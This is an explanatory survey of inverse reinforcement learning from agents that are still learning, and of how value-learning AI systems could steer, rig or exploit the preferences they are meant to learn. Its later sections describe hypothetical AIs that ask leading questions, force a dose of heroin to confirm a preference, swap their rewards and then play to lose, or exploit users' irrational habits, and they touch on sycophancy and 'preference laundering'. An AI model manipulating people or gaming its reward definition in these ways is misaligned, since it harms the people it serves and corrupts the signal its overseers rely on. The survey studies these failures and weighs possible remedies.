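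Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the predictor's error in three ways. The most lenient measure is how much reward someone would lose by taking the action that the predictor ranks highest. The second compares the choice probabilities of two noisy agents, one with the predicted reward function and the other with the true one. The third is the largest gap between the predicted and true reward of any action. In the table, "possible" means that some method makes the average error per round approach zero.

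| What the predictor has to get right | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible, by copying the learner's last action | Conjectured |
| The choice probabilities of a noisy agent | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The reward of every action | Impossible | Possible, by averaging |

They give the same answers for a learner that moves between many situations, except that the predictor estimates each action's long-run value instead of its immediate reward.

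### What a no-regret learner gives away

To find a no-regret learner's best action, the predictor assigns a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to every other action. Anyone acting on this guess copies the learner's action from the round before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the copier loses at most what the learner lost, plus 1 for the first round, when there is nothing to copy. When there are many situations, the predictor copies the learner's last action in each one, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues give only a one-sentence argument that the same bound holds.

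The predictor is closer to imitating a viewer than to learning what they value. After the viewer watches a thriller, its guess implies that they would get nothing from a comedy. That is harmless while thrillers are available, but it is a poor guide to what to offer once the thrillers run out.

The predictor can't do much better in general, as an example with two actions shows. Suppose the learner takes the first action in every round. It has no regret if the rewards are (1, 0), and none if they are (1, 0.9). The predictor sees the same behaviour in both cases, so it has to make the same guesses. If it guesses x for the second reward, it is off by |x| in one case and |x − 0.9| in the other, and these errors add up to at least 0.9. Over 1,000 rounds, the errors in the two cases total at least 900, so in one of them the predictor is off by at least 0.45 a round on average. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues'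 own proof compares equal rewards with rewards of 1 for the first action and 0 for the rest.)

The example also rules out matching the choice probabilities. With β = 1, a noisy agent would take the first action 73% of the time if the rewards were (1, 0), but only 52% of the time if they were (1, 0.9). The difference matters when circumstances change. If the first action's reward falls by 0.5, an agent with rewards of (1, 0) should keep taking it, while one with (1, 0.9) should switch.

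The same result holds for an agent that more clearly counts as a learner. The agent above never tries the second action, so it would do terribly if that action were better. A learner could instead try each action once and then keep the better one. If each action always gives the same reward, this learner loses at most 1 in total whatever the rewards are, and it still behaves identically in the two cases. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example for rewards that vary by chance. Its learner tries actions at random for a set period, roughly 10,000 rounds out of a million, and then commits to whichever did best. It is a no-regret learner in every problem, but its actions don't reveal how much better the chosen action is.

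### Learners that keep making mistakes

A Boltzmann learner's rewards are easier to infer because it never entirely stops taking any action. The predictor counts how often the learner has taken each action and works out which rewards would produce those frequencies. If the learner has taken the first of two actions 73 times in 100, the predictor infers that the first is worth ln(73/27)/β more than the second, or about 1/β. The count includes early choices based on poor estimates, but their influence fades as the estimates improve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this averaging method recovers the reward of every action in the long run, apart from a constant added to all of them.

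The predictor has to know β for this to work, because the same 73 choices imply a difference of 1 if β is 1 and a difference of 0.1 if β is 10. The learner also has to take every action often enough for the predictor to measure its frequency. With β = 10 and rewards of 1 and 0, the learner would take the worse action about once in 22,000 rounds.

A Boltzmann learner therefore reveals its rewards by continuing to make mistakes. With β = 1 and rewards of 1 and 0, it takes the worse action 27% of the time however long it has been learning. It loses 0.27 per round on average, so it isn't a no-regret learner. With a fixed β, a learner can fit both models only if all the actions are equally good. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann rule represents an inability to choose well, rather than learning or exploration.

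The conjectures in the table follow partly from the averaging result. If the predictor's estimate is off by at most e for every action, someone acting on it loses at most 2e, because at worst it overrates the chosen action by e and underrates the best one by e. The averaging result therefore implies that the predictor can find a Boltzmann learner's best action in the long run, and a similar argument covers the choice probabilities. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't prove a sharper bound, in which the total error grows no faster than β times the square root of the product of the number of actions and the number of rounds.

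### What a learner can reveal and an expert can't

The impossibility result rules out a method that works for every no-regret learner, but some no-regret learners do reveal their rewards. Guo and colleagues study one that tries all its options in turn and drops an option once its average reward is clearly below the best. Smaller differences take longer to detect, so an observer who knows the rule can infer the size of the difference from when the learner drops the option. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner has 10,000 rounds, dropping an option after 200 tries implies that it is worse than the best by about 0.61, and dropping it after 800 tries implies a difference of about 0.30.

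An observer who knows the general type of learner but not how cautious it is can still infer relative differences, for example that one option falls twice as far short of the best as another. But Guo and colleagues show that a rough estimate that uses only the number of tries and ignores the details of the learner's rule doesn't become accurate however long the observer watches.

They also prove a limit for every method. If the learner has tried an option n times, the observer's error can't shrink faster than 1/√n, because even someone who saw all n rewards would know the option's average only that precisely. The observer therefore learns least about rejected options from the people who are best at finding what they like, because those people soon lose interest in bad options. The number of times they try a bad option typically grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so watching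 for a million rounds instead of a thousand only doubles the tries and lowers the limit on the error by about 30%.

An observer can sometimes infer preferences from a learner that it couldn't infer from an expert, an agent that has finished learning. Giles and Chan describe an agent with two actions, each of which can lead to an apple or a banana. If both fruits are equally likely whichever action it takes, an expert has no reason to favour either action, so an observer can't tell from its choices which fruit it prefers. But if a learner gets an apple and repeats the action, that suggests it likes apples, while switching suggests it doesn't. Giles and Chan also built an environment in which an expert would behave identically under four different reward functions. An observer watching a reasonably consistent learner there became almost certain of the correct one.

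Watching an agent learn resolves ambiguities that would remain with a competent expert, but it doesn't distinguish a preference from its opposite, so the observer still has to assume something about how the learner responds to good and bad results. Recognising that the agent is learning matters more than getting the details of how it learns right. In one set of Giles and Chan's simulations, observers with a range of mistaken models of how the learner updated its estimates still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%, up from 4% at the start.

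Later research has reduced what the observer needs to know. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) infers the reward from successive changes in the learner's policy, and assumes that the observer knows the parameters of each version. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) replaces those parameters with observations of the learner's actions and situations, but assumes that the observer knows the rule the learner uses to update its policy and how fast it learns.

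*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) relaxes the requirement to know the exact rule, but also changes what the observer tries to recover. The observer watches a friend play slot machines and infers how good the friend currently thinks each machine is, which may differ from how good it really is. The observer assumes that the friend's chance of playing a machine depends in roughly a known way on how good the machine seems to the friend and how uncertain the friend is about it. From those chances, the observer can infer the friend's beliefs. This works only while the friend is still exploring. Once the friend plays one machine nearly all the time, very different beliefs about the others produce almost the same behaviour.

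Estimating the chances also takes a lot of data. In one of their experiments, a simulated learner played between 500 and 2,000 times before each update of its beliefs, so that the observer could count how often it chose each machine. For 40 batches of 500 plays on four machines, their formula guarantees the observer's estimates only to within about 9 percentage points, at 95% confidence. Few people would make 500 choices without learning anything. Even if the observer succeeded, it would learn only what the learner currently believes. From the film viewer's first ten choices, for example, it might correctly infer that they think they like comedies.

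### When the observer decides what comes first

The observers described so far take the learner's experience as given, but a recommender system chooses what to show people and in what order. A made-up example shows how much the order can matter. Two options succeed with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. A learner tries each once and keeps the one that did better, or the one it saw first if they did equally well.

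In 30% of cases, only the better option succeeds (0.6 × 0.5), and in 20%, only the worse one does (0.4 × 0.5). In the remaining 50%, both succeed or both fail, and the learner settles on whichever came first. It therefore settles on the worse option 20% of the time if the better one comes first, and 70% of the time if the worse one does. The order is a frame because it changes neither option, but here it can determine what the learner does from then on.

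Even if the learner chooses the same option a thousand times in a row, its choices all follow from two trials, so watching for longer gives an observer no more evidence about which option is better. Suppose the observer knows the learner's rule and began by thinking each option equally likely to be the better one. If the learner settles on the option it saw first, the probability that this option is better rises from 50% to only 53% (0.8 out of 0.8 + 0.7). If it settles on the option it saw second, the probability rises to 60% (0.3 out of 0.3 + 0.2). An observer who instead treats each of the thousand choices as an expert's will become almost certain that the chosen option is better.

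A learner is less likely to settle on the worse option if it tries both more times first. If it tries each option ten times, its chance of settling on the worse one is about 25% in one order and 41% in the other. With a hundred trials of each, the chances fall to about 7% and 9%. An observer that controls the presentation can therefore influence which option the learner settles on, or make the outcome more informative by getting the learner to keep trying both.

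Chan and colleagues study an assistive bandit, in which a person asks for an option each round but a robot that is trying to help decides which one they get. The person sees the result, while the robot sees only the requests. A natural policy is to provide whatever the person has asked for most often. This works if the person already knows what they want and makes only occasional mistakes. But if the person is still learning and always asks for whatever has done best so far, the two can get stuck on a worse option permanently. After an unlucky early result, the person stops asking for the better option, and the robot treats their requests for the worse one as evidence that they prefer it.

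The robot can avoid this by occasionally providing each option regardless of what the person asks for, so that the person's requests reflect enough experience to be worth following. It does this less and less often but never stops, and otherwise provides what the person has requested most. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair then end up with the best option almost all the time, as long as the person asks most often for the option with the best record.

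People who learn poorly on their own can be easier to help than better learners. Someone who asks for the same option after every success and a different one after every failure does badly alone because they never settle on an option. But each request reveals whether the previous round succeeded, so a robot choosing for them can do as well as if it had seen the rewards itself. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this strategy with a robot's help lost 3.5 points on average, close to the 3.2 lost by the best unaided strategy. The loss doubled when the robot treated the person as an expert who sometimes makes mistakes.

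A robot with the wrong model of how an agent learns can also do harm. One simulated learner usually took the option with the best record and occasionally picked at random. A robot that modelled this correctly raised the learner's total reward over the 50 rounds by 2.1 points, but a robot that assumed the learner already knew the best option lowered it by 4.0. Most robots that modelled some other learning strategy also lowered the reward. All these learners were simple programs, so the figures don't show how much a robot would help or harm a real person.

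Unlike Chan and colleagues, Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a predictor that can't intervene, and their results cover learners that move between situations. They assume less about how the learner chooses, and they try to recover the reward function itself, whereas Chan and colleagues proved results only about how well the person does with help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open what the predictor could gain by acting through the learner.

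### What makes the final choice informative?

A learner's final choice shows that one option is better than another only if the learner tried the other enough times. In the example with two options, one trial of each was far too few, and a hundred made the order almost irrelevant. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022) similarly models a user whose responses are reliable only for items like those they have already experienced. For example, if a viewer has seen only comedies and thrillers, choosing thrillers doesn't show that they prefer them to westerns.

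The reason the learner stopped trying an option matters too. Someone who gave up on comedies after a run of bad ones has revealed more than someone who had planned to watch three of each genre and then pick a favourite. The observer can infer how much better the chosen option is only if when the learner gives up depends on the size of the difference, as it does for Guo and colleagues' learner. The observer therefore needs a record of the trials as well as the final choice.

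Rejections can be more informative than acceptances while an agent is still exploring, because it may accept an option merely out of curiosity. In the model of *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021), a user rejects an item only when they estimate it to be clearly worse than others, so refusing a film reflects a comparison the user has already made.

All of these conditions assume that the learner has a true reward to discover. This assumption holds for a viewer who would have liked thrillers all along, but not for one whose tastes form as they watch. Suppose people come to love whichever genre they see most of in their first month. A viewer who saw mostly thrillers will prefer them, but would have preferred westerns just as sincerely if the service had shown mostly those. Showing that viewer more thrillers would strengthen the preference without providing evidence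 that it existed beforehand.

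## What happens when the observer gains from a particular answer?

A film service that earns more from thrillers than from westerns has a reason to show new viewers thrillers. Most of the observers described so far gained nothing from finding one preference rather than another. But designers usually want a value learner to act on the preference it infers, and they score it by how well it satisfies that preference. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, so the learner can score higher after one answer than after another.

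In a 2016 exchange with Paul Christiano, Armstrong used the example of a robot that can deliver a parcel to someone's home or, with more energy, to their office. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering to the place the person wants, and loses 1 point for the energy to reach the home or 4 to reach the office. (These numbers are invented.) The designers don't know which place people want, so they define the wanted place as whichever one the person names when the robot asks. If the robot asks neutrally, 70% of people say "office". If it asks "Shall I save you the trouble and bring it to your home?", only 10% do.

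The robot's expected score is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9 if it asks neutrally, and 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.7 if it asks the leading question. A robot that maximises its expected score will therefore ask the leading question. If it could force everyone to say "home", it would do that instead and score 9. Nobody programmed it to mislead people, and its inferences are correct by the designers' definition, under which everyone who says "home" wants home delivery.

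A different definition removes the incentive. Suppose the designers tell the robot that each person already wants one of the two places, that 70% want the office, and that the neutral question always gets a truthful answer. They also tell it that the leading question makes 90% of people say "home" regardless of what they want. The robot now learns nothing from the answer to the leading question, so its best option after asking it is to go to the office, for an expected score of 0.7 × 10 − 4 = 3. Asking the neutral question still gives an expected score of 6.9, so the robot asks that one.

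### Can a Bayesian learner gain by steering?

*(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* applies the worry to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a person and an AI system both try to maximise the person's reward function but only the person knows what it is. Armstrong argued that an AI that models people as perfectly rational, and can also predict and manipulate them, could make them confirm whichever reward function is easiest to maximise. He didn't think a wider choice of models would help, because the AI would have the same reason to steer which one it chose, and could end up treating as a bias whatever stood in the way of an easy goal.

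Christiano asked whether Armstrong had ever seen an implementation that would behave like this. He expected designers to build a learner that, like the second delivery robot, treats preferences as already fixed. Such a learner therefore obeys conservation of expected evidence, which means its current beliefs equal the average of the beliefs it might hold later, weighted by how likely it is to reach each one. It can expect to learn from a question, but it can't expect the question to move its beliefs in a direction it has chosen.

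Christiano thought this protected even a badly designed learner. Suppose the designers wrongly tell the AI that people always report their preferences correctly. If the AI treats a request for heroin as evidence that the person likes heroin, it must not realise that its own actions can produce the request, so it has no reason to try to produce one. He said he could not construct a Bayesian agent that did what Armstrong described.

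Jessica Taylor illustrated the point with an example in which an AI thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Getting heroin is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't, and not getting it is worth 0 to both. The AI chooses whether to give the person heroin. In either case, the person then says whether they like it, and the AI expects the report to be correct 80% of the time.

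The AI expects 32% of people to like heroin and correctly say "yes" (0.4 × 0.8), and another 12% to dislike it and wrongly say "yes" (0.6 × 0.2). Someone who says yes therefore has a 32/44 chance of liking heroin. By the same reasoning, someone who says no has an 8/56 chance of liking it.

| The person says | Chance of this answer | Chance that they like heroin, given the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 44% | 73% |
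| No | 56% | 14% |
| Average over both answers | | 40% |

The average is the 40% the AI started with. Giving the person heroin has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1 and, in this AI's model, produces no more information than withholding it, so the AI withholds it. If the AI could first ask an honest question and supply heroin only after a "yes", the expected value would be 0.32 × 5 − 0.12 × 5 = 1, so it would gain by asking.

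But as Taylor pointed out, the AI wrongly predicts that someone it has just given heroin will probably say they don't like it, when they will probably ask for more. She wondered whether Armstrong was assuming that the AI would notice its bad predictions and switch to another model.

She then tried to reconstruct a system that would behave as he feared. It has one model to predict what people will say and another to infer what they value. The first correctly predicts a "yes" after a forced dose, but the second still treats that "yes" as 80% reliable. With Taylor's numbers, and assuming the forecast is certain, the AI expects to end up 73% confident that the person likes heroin. It therefore calculates the expected value of giving the dose as 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5, or about 2.3, and gives it. This system violates conservation of expected evidence, because it can predict that its belief will rise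 from 40% to 73%. Taylor said that, as far as she knew, nobody had proposed such a design as a good way to learn human values, and Christiano also found it strange.

Armstrong replied that this wasn't what he meant. His AI was the one from the first section, which assumes that people are rational and so concludes that they like heroin when someone forces it on them. With Taylor's values, it would give the dose and expect a gain of 5. It would also obey conservation of expected evidence, because it would hold this conditional belief before acting and would expect the "yes". So an AI can do what a manipulator would do without expecting its beliefs to shift. The principle guards against a learner that steers its own conclusions, but it doesn't stop a learner from starting with an absurd model of people.

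Christiano replied that a system with a bad enough model of people is bound to do badly, and that this is a direct objection to the model rather than evidence of a motive to manipulate. The distinction matters much more to a designer than to someone who has been given heroin. A designer would fix a bad model with a better account of people's mistakes, but would fix a motive to manipulate by defining the goal differently. Another participant reported that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the researchers behind CIRL, already knew that a naive version goes wrong with irrational people and was planning work in which the AI would consider hypotheses about the reward function and the person's psychology together.

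Armstrong also thought that it was hard to keep preferences independent of the AI's actions, and that most proposals for value learning failed to do so, probably including those that train a system on people's approval. Christiano replied that he saw only two ways real steering could arise. Designers could write a rule for how the AI should react to what people say, without modelling why they say it, or they could make the preferences depend on what the AI does. He didn't think anyone would do either.

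### Forcing a random answer

A learner that can't push its conclusions in a chosen direction may still interfere with them. In *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, Armstrong, with help from Taylor, lists things an AI could do when a person's answer will decide between two goals the AI thinks equally likely. It could ask casually or emphatically. It could also build a machine that rewires people to answer at random, or one that predicts each person's answer and rewires them to give the opposite. The AI expects a 50% chance of each goal before it acts, and none of these actions changes that expectation.

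The average answer can stay the same even when individuals' answers change. Suppose half of all people would have said "office". Under random rewiring, half still do, but anyone who was going to say "office" has only an even chance of getting an office delivery. With the reversing machine, they have no chance of getting one. Armstrong therefore wanted a stricter condition, in which the expected answer stays the same even given further facts, such as what the person would have said if left alone.

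An AI might randomise simply to save time. If a person would take a week to decide where they want a parcel, a robot that flips a coin for them can start work at once. This doesn't lower the robot's score under its scoring rule, because each goal is as likely as before.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines these ideas for an agent that learns its reward function while also trying to maximise it. A history, h, is the full record of what the agent has done and observed. A learning process is a rule that gives, for every complete history, the probability that each reward function is the right one.

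A learning process is riggable if the agent can change the average reward function it expects to end up with by changing its policy. It is unriggable if the sum

Σ P(h | π) e(h)

over all complete histories is the same for every policy π, from whatever point the agent has reached. Here e(h) is the average of the reward functions that remain possible after h, weighted by their probabilities. This is conservation of expected evidence applied to reward functions.

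The stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, which requires the reward function to depend only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions don't affect. Writing μ for a possible environment, the probability of a reward function R must have the form

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

When a learning process is uninfluenceable, the agent's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function goes with that environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

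Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which to become and adopts the answer as their goal. This same rule can be a different kind of process depending on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Kind of process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents will give the same answer, equally likely to be either career | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same fact |
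| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | If the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career, but the child can't tell in which direction |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks a career by picking a parent |

The stricter condition is that the state of the world at the start should determine what the system learns. Asking a parent seems like a natural way to learn, but it fails this condition if the parents might disagree. Optimists about value learning may still think the condition is too obvious to need stating. In the discussion under *uninfluenceable agents*, a commenter imagines such an optimist replying that of course it should hold, and names Hadfield-Menell and the computer scientist Stuart Russell as examples of these optimists.

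Influenceable processes can go badly wrong even when they are unriggable. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. The chance that its reward will favour white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and then plays to lose.

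A riggable process can lead an agent to do something that is worse by every goal it might have. Suppose being a banker scores 10 on the banker's reward function, being a doctor scores 1 on the doctor's, and asking the mother lowers either score by 1. The child in the last row of the table still asks her, because doing so gives 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking the father gives only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice. They also prove that any riggable process will lead to one after some relabelling of its reward functions, such as swapping or rescaling them.

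Another of their theorems shows that every unriggable process has a matching uninfluenceable one, possibly with a larger set of environments, with the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes lead to the same behaviour. In the matching process for the child with independent parents, if both parents would say "banker", the true reward is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. If the parents would disagree, it is an equal mixture of the two.

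It is implausible that parents who agree on banking make medicine actively bad, so the theorem does little to show that unriggable processes are safe. It resembles the conditional readings in the first section, where an observer can always describe odd behaviour as the faithful pursuit of an odd enough preference. Whether an agent is influencing a preference or discovering one depends partly on which descriptions of the preference the designers will accept.

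### Learning what would have been said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. An AI told to maximise the reward function that someone put in an envelope an hour ago gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the AI can write the contents itself. The remedy is to refer instead to what someone would have written in an hour's time if the designers had never turned the AI on. The AI can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what that person would have written.

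The designers choose a default policy and define the right reward function as the one the process would have learned if the agent had followed that policy. An AI whose default is to do nothing would ignore a request for more heroin from someone it had drugged, because the person wouldn't have asked for it if the AI had done nothing.

The researchers tested the remedy on a simulated agent in a grid of twelve squares. From the agent's starting point, money lies one square north, a stethoscope one square south, the father is one square west, and the mother is two squares east. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope 1 to a doctor, and each step lowers the score by 0.1. Before asking anyone, the ordinary agent gives each career a weight of one half. The counterfactual agent's default is to go to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would say. The table gives the scores of the best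 policies, and its last two columns count the mother's answer as correct.

| The parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", both known in advance | Walks to the mother, then back to the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", known in advance | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
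| Unknown and independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Unknown but the same | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent asks a question whose answer it already knows, because its official goal changes only when it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids a question for the same reason. It could predict that either parent would say "doctor", but until someone tells it so, half of its reward still comes from the money. An observer like this can fail by refusing to ask, as well as by asking in a slanted way.

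The agents learned these policies by trial and error, so the failures can occur without an agent that sets out to deceive. But the ordinary agent does badly in the third row because the researchers stipulated that the mother's answer is correct. If they had made asking the father the default, the ordinary agent would have been right every time. The remedy has the designers choose whom to ask instead of the agent, and they can't derive that choice from the mathematics.

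It has other drawbacks. The agent has to work out what would have happened in a world that never existed. The designers also have to define "asking" and "parent" exactly, which Armstrong and colleagues leave aside as a separate problem. They also think that any process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to keep correcting a system's goal will therefore probably leave it with some incentive to influence their corrections. To avoid this, they would have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance.

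### When there is no fixed preference to protect

An AI may learn the wrong preference, but preferences can also really change, and then it isn't clear which one is right. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to help her order some. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health because that works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but her earlier self might have been horrified.

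Carroll and colleagues represent such cases with a set of reward functions instead of one. The person's state of mind determines which function applies at any moment, and the AI's actions can change it. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first showing scores −100 points. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each later showing 100 points. Over ten rounds, an AI that maximises the approval Bob feels at each moment collects −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 points by showing him conspiracy theories every time. Its running total is positive from the third round onward.

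This system may perfectly track what Bob wants at every moment. It does not have to misread him, because it can make him easier to please. The designers cannot tell from the mathematics alone whether this is a problem, since the same numbers could describe a change that most people would welcome, such as Bob disliking his first few piano lessons and then coming to love the piano.

Carroll and colleagues show that scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences doesn't always remove the AI's incentive to change his preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him one, and will turn him back if he ever loses interest. A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows the opposite failure. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate it. An AI that serves his initial ambition will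 encourage him to write poetry, and will keep doing so after he comes to hate it.

Derek's AI has no reason to rig the learning process. It learned a fixed fact about his original ambition, as an uninfluenceable learner should, and changed his preferences as a side effect of serving them. Protecting the learning process from manipulation therefore doesn't stop an AI from changing the person's preferences.

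Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals that designers might give an AI when preferences can change. They find a flaw in every one.

| What the AI tries to achieve | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Approval at each moment, by the person's preferences at that moment | It pays to make the person easier to please |
| Approval at the end, looking back | Any change is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
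| Satisfaction of the person's initial preferences | It can freeze those preferences, or change them as in Derek's case |
| Satisfaction of the preferences the person would have had without the AI | It can't aim at improving on those preferences, and may still push the person away from them |
| Approval at each moment, but only if preferences develop as they would have without the AI | It often leaves the AI almost nothing to do |
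| Approval of the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the AI can't plan ahead |
| Satisfaction of one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose them, and serving them can still change the person |
| An outcome at least as good as inaction by every preference the person might come to have | Often only inaction qualifies |

Shortening the AI's planning horizon can make slow changes such as Bob's not worth the initial loss. Carroll and colleagues study long horizons in a simple class of cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. They prove that an AI with a long enough horizon will always cause the change if the person's average approval can be higher after it than it could ever be without it. But an AI with a short horizon can't account for later harms, such as the loss of trust that follows when clickbait raises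 engagement. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

These goals also bear on the argument of 2016. Christiano doubted that anyone would tell a system how to react to people's responses without modelling the preferences behind them. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning do something close to this, because they count each click as a reward when it happens. That corresponds to the first row of the table. They compare the usual way of training language models on human feedback to the second row, since people rate a reply after the model has had its chance to persuade them. Christiano's Bayesian learner wouldn't have these incentives, but many systems that learn from people aren't built like it. (The match is approximate, as Carroll and colleagues say, and depends on simplifying how the training works.)

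Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and argue that designers should stop treating preferences as targets and instead govern how AI systems affect the way preferences develop. They regard every elicitation as an intervention in how a preference forms. The paper's July 2026 version suggests, among other things, limiting how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline policy. Suppose that, without a recommender, someone would spend 40% of their reading time on long articles, and the limit is one percentage point a week and five in total. The recommender could lower that share to 35% over five weeks, but no further.

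A limit like this is easier to apply than most of the goals in the table because nobody has to judge which preferences are better. For the same reason, it restricts a teacher who inspires a love of mathematics as much as a website that shortens people's attention spans. It also permits any manipulation small enough to stay within the budget. Its meaning depends on the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran accept will vary with culture and stage of life.

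### Has anyone observed this?

Most of the evidence that a learning system would steer people comes from mathematics and simulation. Carroll and colleagues use small invented examples in which every reward function is known in advance, and leave realistic settings with data from real people to future research. Their examples prove that each goal can fail, but don't show how often it would.

In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated a video recommender. Each day, it chose one of 1,000 videos for a user and earned a point if the user watched it to the end. Every video had five features that appealed to preferences, such as its genre, and five that exploited irrational habits, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user would finish it was exp(−a² − b²), where a measures how badly the video matched the user's preferences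 and b how badly it matched their irrational habits. The user gained 10 − 100a² from watching, which depends only on the match with preferences, and 0 from doing something else.

A recommender with complete information about its users got them to finish about 77% of videos, with an average value to them of about −2.4. One that always chose the video they would like best got them to finish about 46%, with an average value of about +3. A recommender that started with information only about what users liked served them better at first, but got worse as it learned their weaknesses, because it wasn't designed to use that information for their benefit.

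The users' preferences stay fixed in this simulation, so it models exploitation rather than influence. Whether users lose overall also depends on how much Gorman and Armstrong assumed their time was worth. Still, it exposes a risk in the Bayesian defence, which needs a good model of people's mistakes. A system with other goals could use the same model to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for an AI to learn values directly than to learn people's biases and deduce values from behaviour, but the earlier results on underdetermination show how hard it is to learn values without learning biases.

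Some related effects have appeared in real systems. Gorman and Armstrong cite an experiment in which people sometimes clicked on more links because they couldn't find what they were looking for. A system that maximised clicks would have made this problem worse. Carroll and colleagues name clickbait and sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users, as documented cases of undesirable influence that fit the incentives they describe. But these cases mainly show systems getting clicks and good ratings, and a person can rate a flattering reply highly without any change in what they want.

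There is better evidence that people's preferences can shift during an interaction. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it. This happened most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, which supports Armstrong's guess about whose preferences are most changeable. Kanwal and Tran also describe an experiment in which simple automated agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of people in a network, and cooperation rose overall. The agents had a measured effect on behaviour, but people may have cooperated more because their circumstances changed, not because they came to care more about cooperating.

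Claims that systems shift the preferences they serve go beyond this evidence. Kanwal and Tran say that YouTube can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend, but they offer this as an illustration, without data. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a personalised model gradually shifts its users' preferences to suit its own objectives, so that it seems to be serving its users. The warning follows from the incentives, but the paper does not measure whether this happens.

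Preference laundering would be hard to detect from a system's own records, because satisfaction would rise whether the system was learning what people wanted or changing what they wanted. A researcher would need to compare users with people who hadn't used the system, by later asking both groups questions that the system had no part in choosing. The follow-up to the choice blindness experiments did part of this by questioning people again a week later. But the experimenters had picked the direction of the change, and no system stood to gain from it.

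## How can questions be put so that the answers depend less on the asker?

The delivery robot in the previous section could get more people to say "home" by changing its question. An observer can guard against this by asking the question in several ways and relying only on the rankings that stay the same. Two pairs of economists independently formalized this method.

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, describe a choice by two things: the set of options, A, and the frame, f, in which the person meets them. A frame might be the order of a list, a default option, the number of advertisements for each product or a deadline. The function c(A, f) gives the person's choice for every set and every frame. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, use a similar description and add a rule for ranking the options. An option x ranks above an option y if the person never chooses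 y when x is available, whatever the frame and whatever else is on offer:

x P* y if c(A, f) ≠ y for every frame f and every set A that contains both x and y

They call P* the unambiguous choice relation. Suppose the robot can also leave parcels in a locker, and its designers write four versions of the question. The versions differ in whether they mention how much energy each delivery uses and in whether the office comes first or last in the list of places. The table shows invented answers for one customer.

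| Version of the question | Home or office? | Home or locker? | Office or locker? | Any of the three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, office last | Home | Home | Office | Home |
| Plain, office first | Office | Home | Office | Office |
| Mentions energy, office last | Home | Home | Locker | Home |
| Mentions energy, office first | Home | Home | Office | Home |

The customer never picks the locker when home is available, so home ranks above the locker. Home and the office stay unranked because the customer picks the office in the second row and home in the others. The office and the locker stay unranked because of the third row. The robot can now avoid the locker when it can deliver to the customer's home. If it can't, it has no basis for choosing between the office and the locker.

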